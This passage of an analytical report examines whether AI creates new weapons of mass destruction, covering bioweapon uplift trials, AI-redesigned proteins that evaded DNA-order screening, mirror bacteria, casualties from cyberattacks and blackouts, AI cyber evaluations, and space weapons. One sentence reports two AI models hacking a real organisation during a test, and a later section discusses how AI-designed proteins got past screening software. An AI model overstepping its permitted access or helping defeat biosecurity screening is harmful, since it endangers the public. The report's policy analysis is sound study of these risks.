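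The transcripts and surveys suggest why the models' high test scores did not carry over to lab work. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and a novice would have trouble spotting these mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

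The trial was in some ways easier than making a weapon. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything or hide, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But the trial also understated the danger in one way, because it compared averages, and a group of attackers needs only one member who is unusually good at these tasks.

### Why better advice has a limit

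A model can give excellent advice and still make little difference to the outcome. For example, suppose a project has four steps that must all succeed, and their chances of success are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. These numbers are invented and do not describe any real weapon. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of these numbers, 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

Now suppose the first two steps depend mostly on knowledge, and AI raises their probabilities of success to 0.9 and 0.6. The last two depend on manual skill, materials and equipment, and their probabilities don't change.

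| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| AI helps with steps 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0162 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| AI helps, and three tries at step 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.271 | 0.3 | about 0.044 |

AI has made success more than five times as likely, but the project still fails more than 98% of the time. Even perfect knowledge could not raise the chance of success above 3% if the last two steps stayed the same. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempted biological attacks killed nobody, as far as investigators could tell.

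The limit assumes that the chances of completing the last two steps stay fixed, which may not be true. If AI saves an attacker enough time to try step 3 three times instead of once, the chance of completing it rises from 0.1 to 0.271, and the overall chance passes the limit. So a model could make a large difference without teaching anyone a manual skill. The faster progress in the Cambridge trial is a reason to take this possibility seriously, even though few or no additional people finished.

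The overall risk also depends on how many groups try. With a 0.003 probability of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 separate groups would succeed in one attempt each is about 26%. With a probability of 0.0162, it is about 80%. AI might also encourage more groups to try.

But the finished weapon is the same in every row of the table. These numbers describe how likely someone is to make it, not how many people it would kill.

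### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The trial tested models that are now old. Participants began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and a more powerful class of model, sold as Fable and Mythos.

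Whether the trial's results still apply probably depends on why people failed. The models gave some wrong DNA sequences, and later models are very likely better at this. People also handled cells clumsily, and a model that can explain mistakes from a photograph might help with that too. The trial is therefore still a good guide to how hard the laboratory work is for a beginner, but it is a poor guide to how much advice from current models would help. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

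The research has a bigger gap on people who already have training, because no published trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a physical laboratory. They are better placed than novices to notice a model's errors and ask useful follow-up questions, and they already have some of the manual skill that novices lack. AI did improve their written plans in an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026 with 33 participants. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

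Most of the evidence about current models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic uses two thresholds that correspond roughly to who can make these weapons and what the weapons can do. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the very scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to make novel ones.

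Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, a model in the more powerful class, and saw several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The CB-1 judgment is partly a precaution and does not establish that novices can now make weapons. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices.

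When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That goes well beyond what the Cambridge trial tested, because such attackers would already have staff and laboratories.

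The company reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November, after an exercise in which teams of specialists used the model to write research reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model; the estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without help they could not have done it in the 16 hours available. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computation, and bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

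The model looks like a very fast research assistant with poor scientific taste, and the worry is that its taste could improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would count as crossing it. He also doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 raised the related problem that much of the evidence came from tests that need a lot of human labour, and that the newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May.

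There is also some evidence of attempted misuse, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, nearly all on models less powerful than Fable or Mythos. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* counts five biological cases, but its headline overstates the evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes one of them, a request for help with a grant application for research that could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicant was probably a trained scientist and may have had no hostile purpose.

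In the same report, Anthropic said its 2025 models were "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models.

Access now depends partly on permissions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone but has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. A member of the public and a vetted laboratory can therefore get quite different amounts of help from the same model. This protection lasts only until somebody bypasses the safeguards, steals the model or publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

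### Have design tools raised the ceiling?

The best-known warning that AI could make these weapons more harmful comes from chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) described how a small American drug company had its own software look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. The software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included a known nerve agent, several other chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more poisonous.

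The researchers made none of these molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. Even if some of the predictions were right, the molecules might not make chemical weapons much deadlier, because the most toxic known nerve agents already kill in tiny doses. A more toxic molecule reduces the amount an attacker must produce, but poison does not multiply, so the attacker must still get it to every victim. Its main attraction might be that nobody is looking for it, although the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those it does not list.

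The most discussed result in biology concerns getting past the software that companies making DNA to order use to check orders for anything dangerous. In a *Science* study led from Microsoft, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 altered versions on a computer. The screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

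Screening is one of the barriers between an attacker and a known weapon, so this result mainly concerns who can make weapons. An altered toxin that slips through an order check is no deadlier than the original and may not work at all. In a follow-up with harmless stand-in proteins, Ikonomova and colleagues (2025) found that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection while keeping its function. The 3% of sequences that still got through are worrying, but many would probably have been useless to an attacker.

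The strongest evidence that AI can design something that lives and spreads comes from bacteriophages. King and colleagues (2025), at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, used the Evo models to write complete genomes for phages based on a well-studied natural one. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some differed substantially from anything known in nature, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage.

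This was an advance because earlier tools had designed single proteins, not whole working genomes. But phages cannot infect people, and this one has a genome of only about 5,400 letters. The team started from a natural template, and about 95% of the designs failed. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The experiment shows that AI can produce a working virus that had not evolved naturally, but not that it can produce one worse for people than existing diseases.

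Whether AI could eventually increase the most harm a biological weapon can do is one of the main disagreements in the field. Those who think it could argue that evolution favours pathogens that reproduce, not pathogens that kill as many people as possible, so a designer with a different goal might find combinations of traits that natural selection never would. Those who doubt it argue that AI tools learn from examples, and scientists have few reliable measurements of what makes a disease spread and kill in a human population. A phage designer can quickly test 300 candidates on a dish of bacteria, but a weapon designer has no comparable way to learn how a new disease would behave among people. This lack of data makes a large, dependable increase in harm difficult for now. It is less reassuring about an accident or a reckless release, since neither requires the designer to know what will happen.

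A successful design would still be a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's phrase "novel weapons" can mislead because it means new agents within those categories.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the hardest case for this way of classifying weapons. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things on Earth almost always use the same form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

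Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Writing in *Science*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) asked researchers not to try. Some of the 38 scientists in the group had previously worked towards making one. Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The group feared that a mirror bacterium would escape much of this recognition, cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Scientists disagree about how well one would survive outside a laboratory, partly because many nutrients may have the wrong handedness for it.

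There is a respectable argument that a mirror bacterium would be a new type of weapon. Ordinary pathogens are adapted to their hosts, and most infect only some species. A mirror bacterium might kill a wide range of species without any such adaptation, because their defences would not detect it. The Soviet memorandum of 1977 defined a new type of weapon by "qualitatively new principles of action", and escaping detection in this way could plausibly be one. The potential scale of harm also exceeds that of the weapons on the 1948 list, since an organism that destroyed crops and wild plants could cause famine on several continents.

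The argument that mirror bacteria would not be a new class of weapon is simpler and stronger. A mirror bacterium would be a living microbe that multiplied inside its victims and killed them by infection. The 1948 definition includes "lethal biological weapons" and sets no condition on the handedness of their molecules. The Biological Weapons Convention likewise covers microbial agents whatever their origin. The severity of the failure of the body's defences would be new, but it would differ only in degree from their failure against a novel virus to which nobody was immune.

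It is also unclear who would want one as a weapon. An attacker could not aim it, call it back or count on protecting their own side, so it would appeal only to someone who wanted to threaten or destroy everybody. The more likely danger is that scientists would make one for ordinary research and fail to contain it.

Mirror life is not a product of AI either. The remaining obstacles are mostly in chemistry and in building a working cell from its parts. AI could speed up that work, as it could much of biology, but the scientists' warning would apply even without AI. In a small study by Esvelt (2025), trained biologists who used language models to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria did slightly worse than those who worked without them, though the difference was not significant and the models have improved since.

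## Could a cyberattack using AI kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction?

Malicious code, unlike an engineered germ, falls outside the four recognised categories of weapon of mass destruction, so the question is whether it can kill enough people to count as one. Nobody has shown that any single cyberattack has killed hundreds of people. That may be because of limits on what code can do, or only because of the aims of the people who have used it so far.

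### From intrusion to death

Code cannot hurt anyone directly, so a lethal cyberattack has to pass through several stages. The attacker must first get into a computer network, then reach systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps or circuit breakers, or that people depend on, such as hospital records, and make them fail. The failure must then expose people to something deadly, such as flood water, cold or a missed diagnosis, and they must be unable to escape or get help in time.

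Each stage has its own obstacles. Many industrial controllers sit on a separate network from the office computers. Engineers fit dangerous equipment with relief valves and independent safety controllers, which shut a process down when its pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. Operators can often take manual control, and hospitals have backup generators. Breaking into the network is therefore only part of the work, and the later stages require more knowledge of turbines or chemistry than of computers.

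A power cut kills mostly by depriving people of something they need, rather than directly, as a bursting dam does. Every death that researchers or officials have publicly linked to a cyberattack seems to have been indirect in this way, happening because a service stopped.

### The record so far

Stuxnet, the most famous destructive cyberattack, killed nobody. Most analysts attribute the program to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers around the world but did almost nothing to them, because it was designed for one particular arrangement of equipment.

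Hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv a year later. The first outage lasted up to six hours and the second about an hour. Ukrainian engineers restored power largely by going to substations and working the switches by hand. Neither attack is confirmed to have killed anyone.

NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, began in June 2017 as an attack on users of a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to shipping, drug and delivery companies in many countries and permanently scrambled their data. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, but nobody has confirmed a death. A 2022 attack on a satellite network also disrupted services well beyond Ukraine without any known deaths.

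ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that, according to Poland's domestic intelligence service, attackers breached water plants in five towns in 2025 and in some cases could have changed equipment settings. The service described a risk to the continuity of the water supply, a less serious harm than mass poisoning.

The best evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 that used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare patients already in hospital when an attack began with patients at hospitals that were not attacked or were attacked only later.

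In this early version of the study, the risk of dying in hospital rose by 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison group, and the smaller figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives a rise of 34 to 38%. The effect was larger in the most disruptive attacks. But McGlave and her co-authors found no matching increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients may have died only slightly earlier than they otherwise would have. They also found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the patients turned away.

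The absolute number of deaths is small. SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, reports an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or fewer than one for each of the 74 attacks. The true total must be higher, because younger patients die too, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to match the death toll at Hiroshima.

Proving that an attack killed a particular person is much harder. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. A year later King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed such a link. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that patient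 care suffered in 170 incidents, including one with severe harm and 14 with moderate harm.

Security measures that hospitals add after a cyberattack may themselves contribute to deaths. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study that linked data breaches at US hospitals to more deaths among heart patients in the following months or years. The researchers attributed the additional deaths to these measures rather than to the hackers' code.

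These numbers are a poor guide to what an attacker trying to kill people could do, because ransomware gangs want money and most states that hack power grids have so far wanted to coerce or disrupt. The record shows that cyberattacks can kill people even when nobody intends it, but that they have not killed many people this way.

### How many people would a blackout kill?

Electricity is a good test because many other services depend on it and researchers have measured deaths when it fails. On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. No attack caused it, although a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. All of New York City, with more than eight million people, lost power on a hot day. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the outage stopped lifts, as well as the pumps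 that supplied drinking water in buildings of more than six floors.

In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and day of the week. On the blackout days, accidental deaths were 122% above the expected level and other deaths were 25% above it, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so these were not simply people who would have died a few days later. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies among the likely reasons.

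Ninety deaths among eight million people is 11.25 per million. At that rate, a similar blackout across 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, would cause about 3,700 deaths:

90 ÷ 8,000,000 × 330,000,000 ≈ 3,700

That would be a national disaster, with more deaths than the attacks of 11 September 2001. The toll would still be less than 3% of Hiroshima's, and under half the number of Americans who die on an ordinary day.

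The estimate is rough. Non-accidental deaths in New York were plausibly 12% to 41% above normal, and that uncertainty alone would put the national figure between about 1,700 and 5,900. New York may also be a bad model for the rest of the country, because it has unusually many tall buildings and that day was hot.

A more recent blackout suggests a lower death rate. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and detected none in Portugal. It found no clear excess in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people had died a few days early. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García,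 León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 deaths, with a range that included zero. The affected regions of the two countries have about 55 million people, so 167 deaths there would correspond to about 1,000 in a population of 330 million.

These outages were short, and in a longer one deaths could rise much faster than the length of the outage. Hospital generators run out of fuel after a few days unless somebody delivers more, water and sewage systems fail, insulin spoils and shops run out of food. Multiplying 3,700 deaths over two days by 15 to get 55,000 would therefore not give a reliable estimate for a month.

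Other effects work in the opposite direction. The frailest people tend to die first, while others leave or receive help, and engineers reconnect hospitals before offices. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with those that did not. Residents of the homes that lost power had about 25% higher mortality after seven days but only about 10% higher after 30 days, presumably because most homes had power again by then.

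The closest thing to a real test of a long outage is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017 and some residents waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, in a population of about 3.3 million.

| Event | Extra deaths | Population | Deaths per million | Same rate for 330 million people |
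|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 167 | 55 million | 3 | 1,000 |
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 | 3,700 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 3.3 million | 900 | 300,000 |

The last figure is more than twice the toll at Hiroshima. It exaggerates what a cyberattack alone would do, because the hurricane also wrecked homes, roads and telephone networks. But Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, whereas a whole country without power would need help from abroad. Even so, the table shows that the death toll would depend mainly on how long an attacker could keep the power off.

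If an attack damages only software, operators can usually replace it in days. To black out a country for months, an attacker would probably have to destroy equipment, especially the large transformers that can take a year or more to replace. Remote commands can in principle cause physical damage, and engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator that way in a 2007 test. But no attacker has destroyed generators or transformers across a whole grid, and doing so would require defeating many different protection systems at about the same time.

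### What AI changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The company said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a month later that governments were alarmed, while many people in cybersecurity thought the reaction was overblown.

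Finding a flaw in software and exploiting it are different skills. Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it to crash or take control of a program. An attacker who has no known flaw to use needs both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on each.

AI models clearly improved at exploiting flaws. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests into one index and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

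The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws might be that it generally raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

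Tests on industrial equipment are more relevant to mass casualties than browser bugs are. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks for models to attack, and one of them, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed that attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in February the institute shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, and then found that the newest models had exceeded the faster estimate.

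A simulation can leave out much of what protects a real plant, such as staff who notice that something is wrong. But the two OpenAI models hacked a real organisation, Hugging Face, during a test. Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' own security reports, note that criminals and state-linked groups are also using AI tools in real operations.

Restricting one model can only delay wider access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discussed a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful offensive tools from hostile actors.

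All this makes the early stages of an attack quicker and cheaper, so more people could attempt one, but it does not by itself make an attack that stops a pump any deadlier. The same models also help defenders find and fix flaws, although factories and utilities are often slow to install fixes because they have to stop equipment to do so.

AI could raise the death toll if it let one attacker strike many places at once. Thomas Rid, a scholar of war then at King's College London, argued in The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012) that the more powerful a cyber weapon is, the more limited its damage. A weapon that reaches deep into one system usually works only on that system, as Stuxnet did. Code that spreads widely, like NotPetya, tends to do something simpler, such as scrambling files. An attacker who wanted to wreck 50 power stations might therefore need 50 separate weapons, each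 with its own research and testing.

That limit existed largely because skilled labour was scarce, and AI agents could supply more of it. If agents could study 50 plants in parallel and write a different attack for each, Rid's paradox would be much weaker. The agents would still need accurate information about each plant, some of which exists only on paper or in engineers' heads, and a way to check that an attack would work before launching it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything like this. But it is the most plausible way for AI to make cyberattacks a mass danger rather than a local one, and the trend in test results makes it less far-fetched than it was in 2012.

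### Should some cyber weapons count as WMD?

The comparison between cyber and nuclear weapons is well over a decade old. *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (Cirenza, 2016) quotes a Chinese general and the American politician John Kerry making it in 2013, with Kerry calling cyber "the 21st century nuclear weapons equivalent". A 2008 report from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, had already proposed the term "electronic weapons of mass destruction" for malware and networks of hijacked computers. Susan Brenner, a law professor, disagreed on her blog CYB3RCRIM3 (2008), saying that people who equated computers with bombs, germs and poisons misunderstood how computers work as weapons.

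Benjamin Hatch, a US Air Force officer, made a narrower and better case (Hatch, 2018). He wanted to classify as WMD only those cyber weapons designed to cause mass casualties or mass destruction. He took three conditions from Al Mauroni, an American WMD specialist. A WMD must be designed as a weapon, be able to cause more than 1,000 deaths or injuries at a single point in time and space, and be recognised by international conventions as a special category.

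Stuxnet adequately meets the first condition. To show that a cyberattack could cause mass casualties, Hatch used three examples from the Pentagon's law of war manual: causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. As evidence of international recognition, he cited a 2013 agreement among UN experts that international law applies in cyberspace.

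The argument about recognition is weak because international law also applies to rifles, which are not a special category of weapon. The casualty examples are also less helpful than they look, because the Pentagon's lawyers were illustrating what would legally count as a use of force and did not need to show that anybody could carry out such an attack. Hatch himself acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet had effects on the scale of a WMD.

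The examples also differ greatly in how many people they could kill. An airliner carries a few hundred people, and most have collision-warning equipment that works without ground controllers. The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, though an international study estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. Dam failures can kill more people. When the Banqiao dam and others failed in central China in 1975, after extraordinary rain, the floods killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates that include disease and famine exceed 100,000.

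An attack on a dam is therefore the cyberattack most likely to meet the 1948 test, because it could drown enough people. But opening a dam's gates releases far less water than a collapse would, and Banqiao collapsed because a record flood went over the top. An attacker would need a suitable dam, many people downstream with no warning, and probably exceptional weather.

Hatch's requirement of a single point in time and space also excludes a national blackout. The 3,700 deaths in the New York calculation would be spread across a continent, and most would look like ordinary heart attacks and accidents until statisticians counted them. The 1948 definition has no such requirement, so a long enough blackout might qualify if "destructive effect" included deaths from the loss of a service.

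Critics answer that cyber weapons cause mass disruption, not mass death. A 2009 study for RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that strategic cyberwar would annoy an adversary but not disarm it. Some officials tried to avoid this objection by widening the term. In 2004 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote of "weapons of mass destruction or effect", which could include an attack that caused chaos without killing anyone. Batsanov's "mass impact" widens the term in much the same way. A definition that doesn't require mass death loses the comparison with Hiroshima that makes the label so powerful.

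The expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a single estimate for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combined, so it does not answer the question either.

For now, the critics have the stronger argument about existing cyber weapons. Their argument is weaker as a prediction because it relies on attacks that were short, narrow or commercial, and the Puerto Rican figures show how many people a long failure of basic services can kill.

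### If the target is a chemical plant

Chemical plants are another place where one intrusion might kill thousands. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. The leak was not a cyberattack, but in 2017 hackers used a program called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down and nobody was hurt. Investigators were worried because the controllers are meant to prevent an explosion or a leak if everything else fails.

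If a similar attack released a cloud of poison over a city, the victims would die of poisoning, which is how chemical weapons kill. If weapons are classified by how they kill, this would be a chemical attack, even though "cyber weapon" would be a natural label because the attacker used only code. The code would have served the same purpose as a bomb placed under the tank.

Governments do not always reason this way. NATO aircraft bombed the industrial complex at Pančevo in Serbia in 1999 and released large amounts of toxic chemicals, but most governments treated this as an attack on an industrial site, not the use of a chemical weapon. The attackers had neither made the chemicals nor chosen them as a poison. Someone who hacked a plant to gas the neighbourhood would be choosing the chemicals as a poison, so "chemical weapon" would describe that attack better.

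Neither answer makes the attack a new means of harm. If the weapon is the chemical, chemical weapons have been on the list since 1948. If the weapon is the code, it has done what explosives could do, and explosives used to burst a chemical tank are not WMD. The same reasoning applies to the nuclear meltdown Hatch describes, whose victims would die of radiation, and to an intrusion into nuclear command systems that caused a launch.

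An attacker with suitable software could strike several chemical plants on the same night from another country, whereas a saboteur with explosives has to get past the fence at each one. If AI made such attacks practical, the result would be a new system for causing chemical disasters, and emergency services that had planned for one leak at a time would face several at once.

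## What do satellites and space weapons add?

Only about ten people are usually in orbit, so a space weapon can kill on a mass scale only through its effects on the ground. An attacker could strike the ground from space, attack satellites that people on Earth depend on, or use satellites to guide other weapons. Whether any of these would be a new WMD depends, as before, on how many people would die and how they would die.

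### Striking the ground from orbit

The best-known proposal is to drop metal rods from satellites. Jerry Pournelle thought of it while working at Boeing in the 1950s, and a 2003 US Air Force planning document listed "hypervelocity rod bundles" as a future possibility. The rods would do their damage through speed, without explosives.

The usual example is a tungsten rod about six metres long and 30 centimetres wide, which would weigh about 8,300 kilograms. If it hit the ground at ten times the speed of sound, or 3,400 metres per second, its energy would be:

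½ × 8,300 × 3,400² ≈ 48 billion joules, or about 11.5 tonnes of TNT

That is roughly the yield of the biggest American blast bomb, which a cargo plane can drop. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, so matching it would take some 1,300 rods. Even if the rods hit at their full orbital speed of 7.8 kilometres per second, it would take about 250, weighing some 2,000 tonnes in total. Many small blasts damage a larger area than one large blast of the same total energy, but much of each rod's energy would go into making a deep hole.

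This has stayed a concept for reasons besides weight. A rod released from a satellite stays in orbit unless a rocket slows it down. A satellite in low orbit also passes within reach of a given target only occasionally, so an attacker who wanted to strike promptly would need dozens of satellites, most of them out of reach of the target at any moment. A long-range missile needs no such fleet and arrives in about half an hour. Cheaper launches would lower the cost, but the rods would still need rockets and the attacker would still need dozens of satellites.

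A single rod clearly does too little damage to pass the 1948 test. A thousand dropped together might pass, but only if they are counted as one weapon, as the Tokyo firebombs would have to be.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a system that could send a warhead part of the way around the Earth, over Antarctica, to avoid American radars that faced north. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), an American think tank, sees the same approach in Russia's Sarmat missile, which Russia tested in May 2026. Such a missile might well count as a new system in the sense the Soviet Union used in 1977, but it carries an ordinary nuclear warhead.

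Countries are more likely to put lasers in orbit than rods, but the lasers would target other satellites. Altman (2026) reports in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* that US military intelligence expects that China could have such weapons by the end of the decade.

### Attacking satellites and the services they provide

The most consequential known attack on a satellite service targeted the network on the ground rather than the satellite. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled much of a broadband network belonging to Viasat, an American company. They got in through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the section that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working. About 5,800 wind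 turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, although they kept generating power. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

The attack helped an invading army by disrupting its enemy's communications, but it is not known to have directly caused any deaths. Viasat had to replace many of the modems, which was expensive and slow but did not require a satellite launch.

Losing satellite navigation would be more serious, because the satellites also supply the time. Each one carries atomic clocks and broadcasts their readings, which lets a receiver set its clock to well within a millionth of a second. Power companies use these signals to compare conditions at distant substations and to locate faults. Banks and exchanges use them to record the order of trades, and mobile-phone and emergency-radio networks use them to keep transmitters synchronized.

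A mild test of this dependence came in January 2016, when an error by the operators of GPS, the American navigation system, put the time on some satellites out by about 13 millionths of a second. The error disrupted telecommunications equipment for around 12 hours and caused problems with some emergency radios in North America, but nobody seems to have died. Many networks have backup clocks that keep accurate time for hours or days, and many receivers can also use the European, Russian or Chinese systems. Even so, a 2019 study by the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day.

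Attackers can also interfere with satellite navigation from the ground. The signals are very weak when they reach receivers, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Secure World Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) describes a large increase in jamming in Iran and discusses spoofing of Starlink, the satellite internet service. Such interference can endanger ships and aircraft, but a transmitter on the ground affects only receivers within its range.

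### A nuclear weapon against satellites

A nuclear explosion in orbit is probably the fastest way to destroy many satellites. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) modelled what a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic would do to about 13,300 satellites.

The initial burst of X-rays disabled only 2.9% of the satellites, because most were too far away or behind the Earth. The bomb's radioactive debris did more damage by continuing to emit electrons, many of which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites absorbed more radiation each time they passed through this belt. A quarter had failed after one day, 78% after three days and 98% after a week.

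| Explosive yield | Satellites less resistant to radiation | Satellites three times as resistant |
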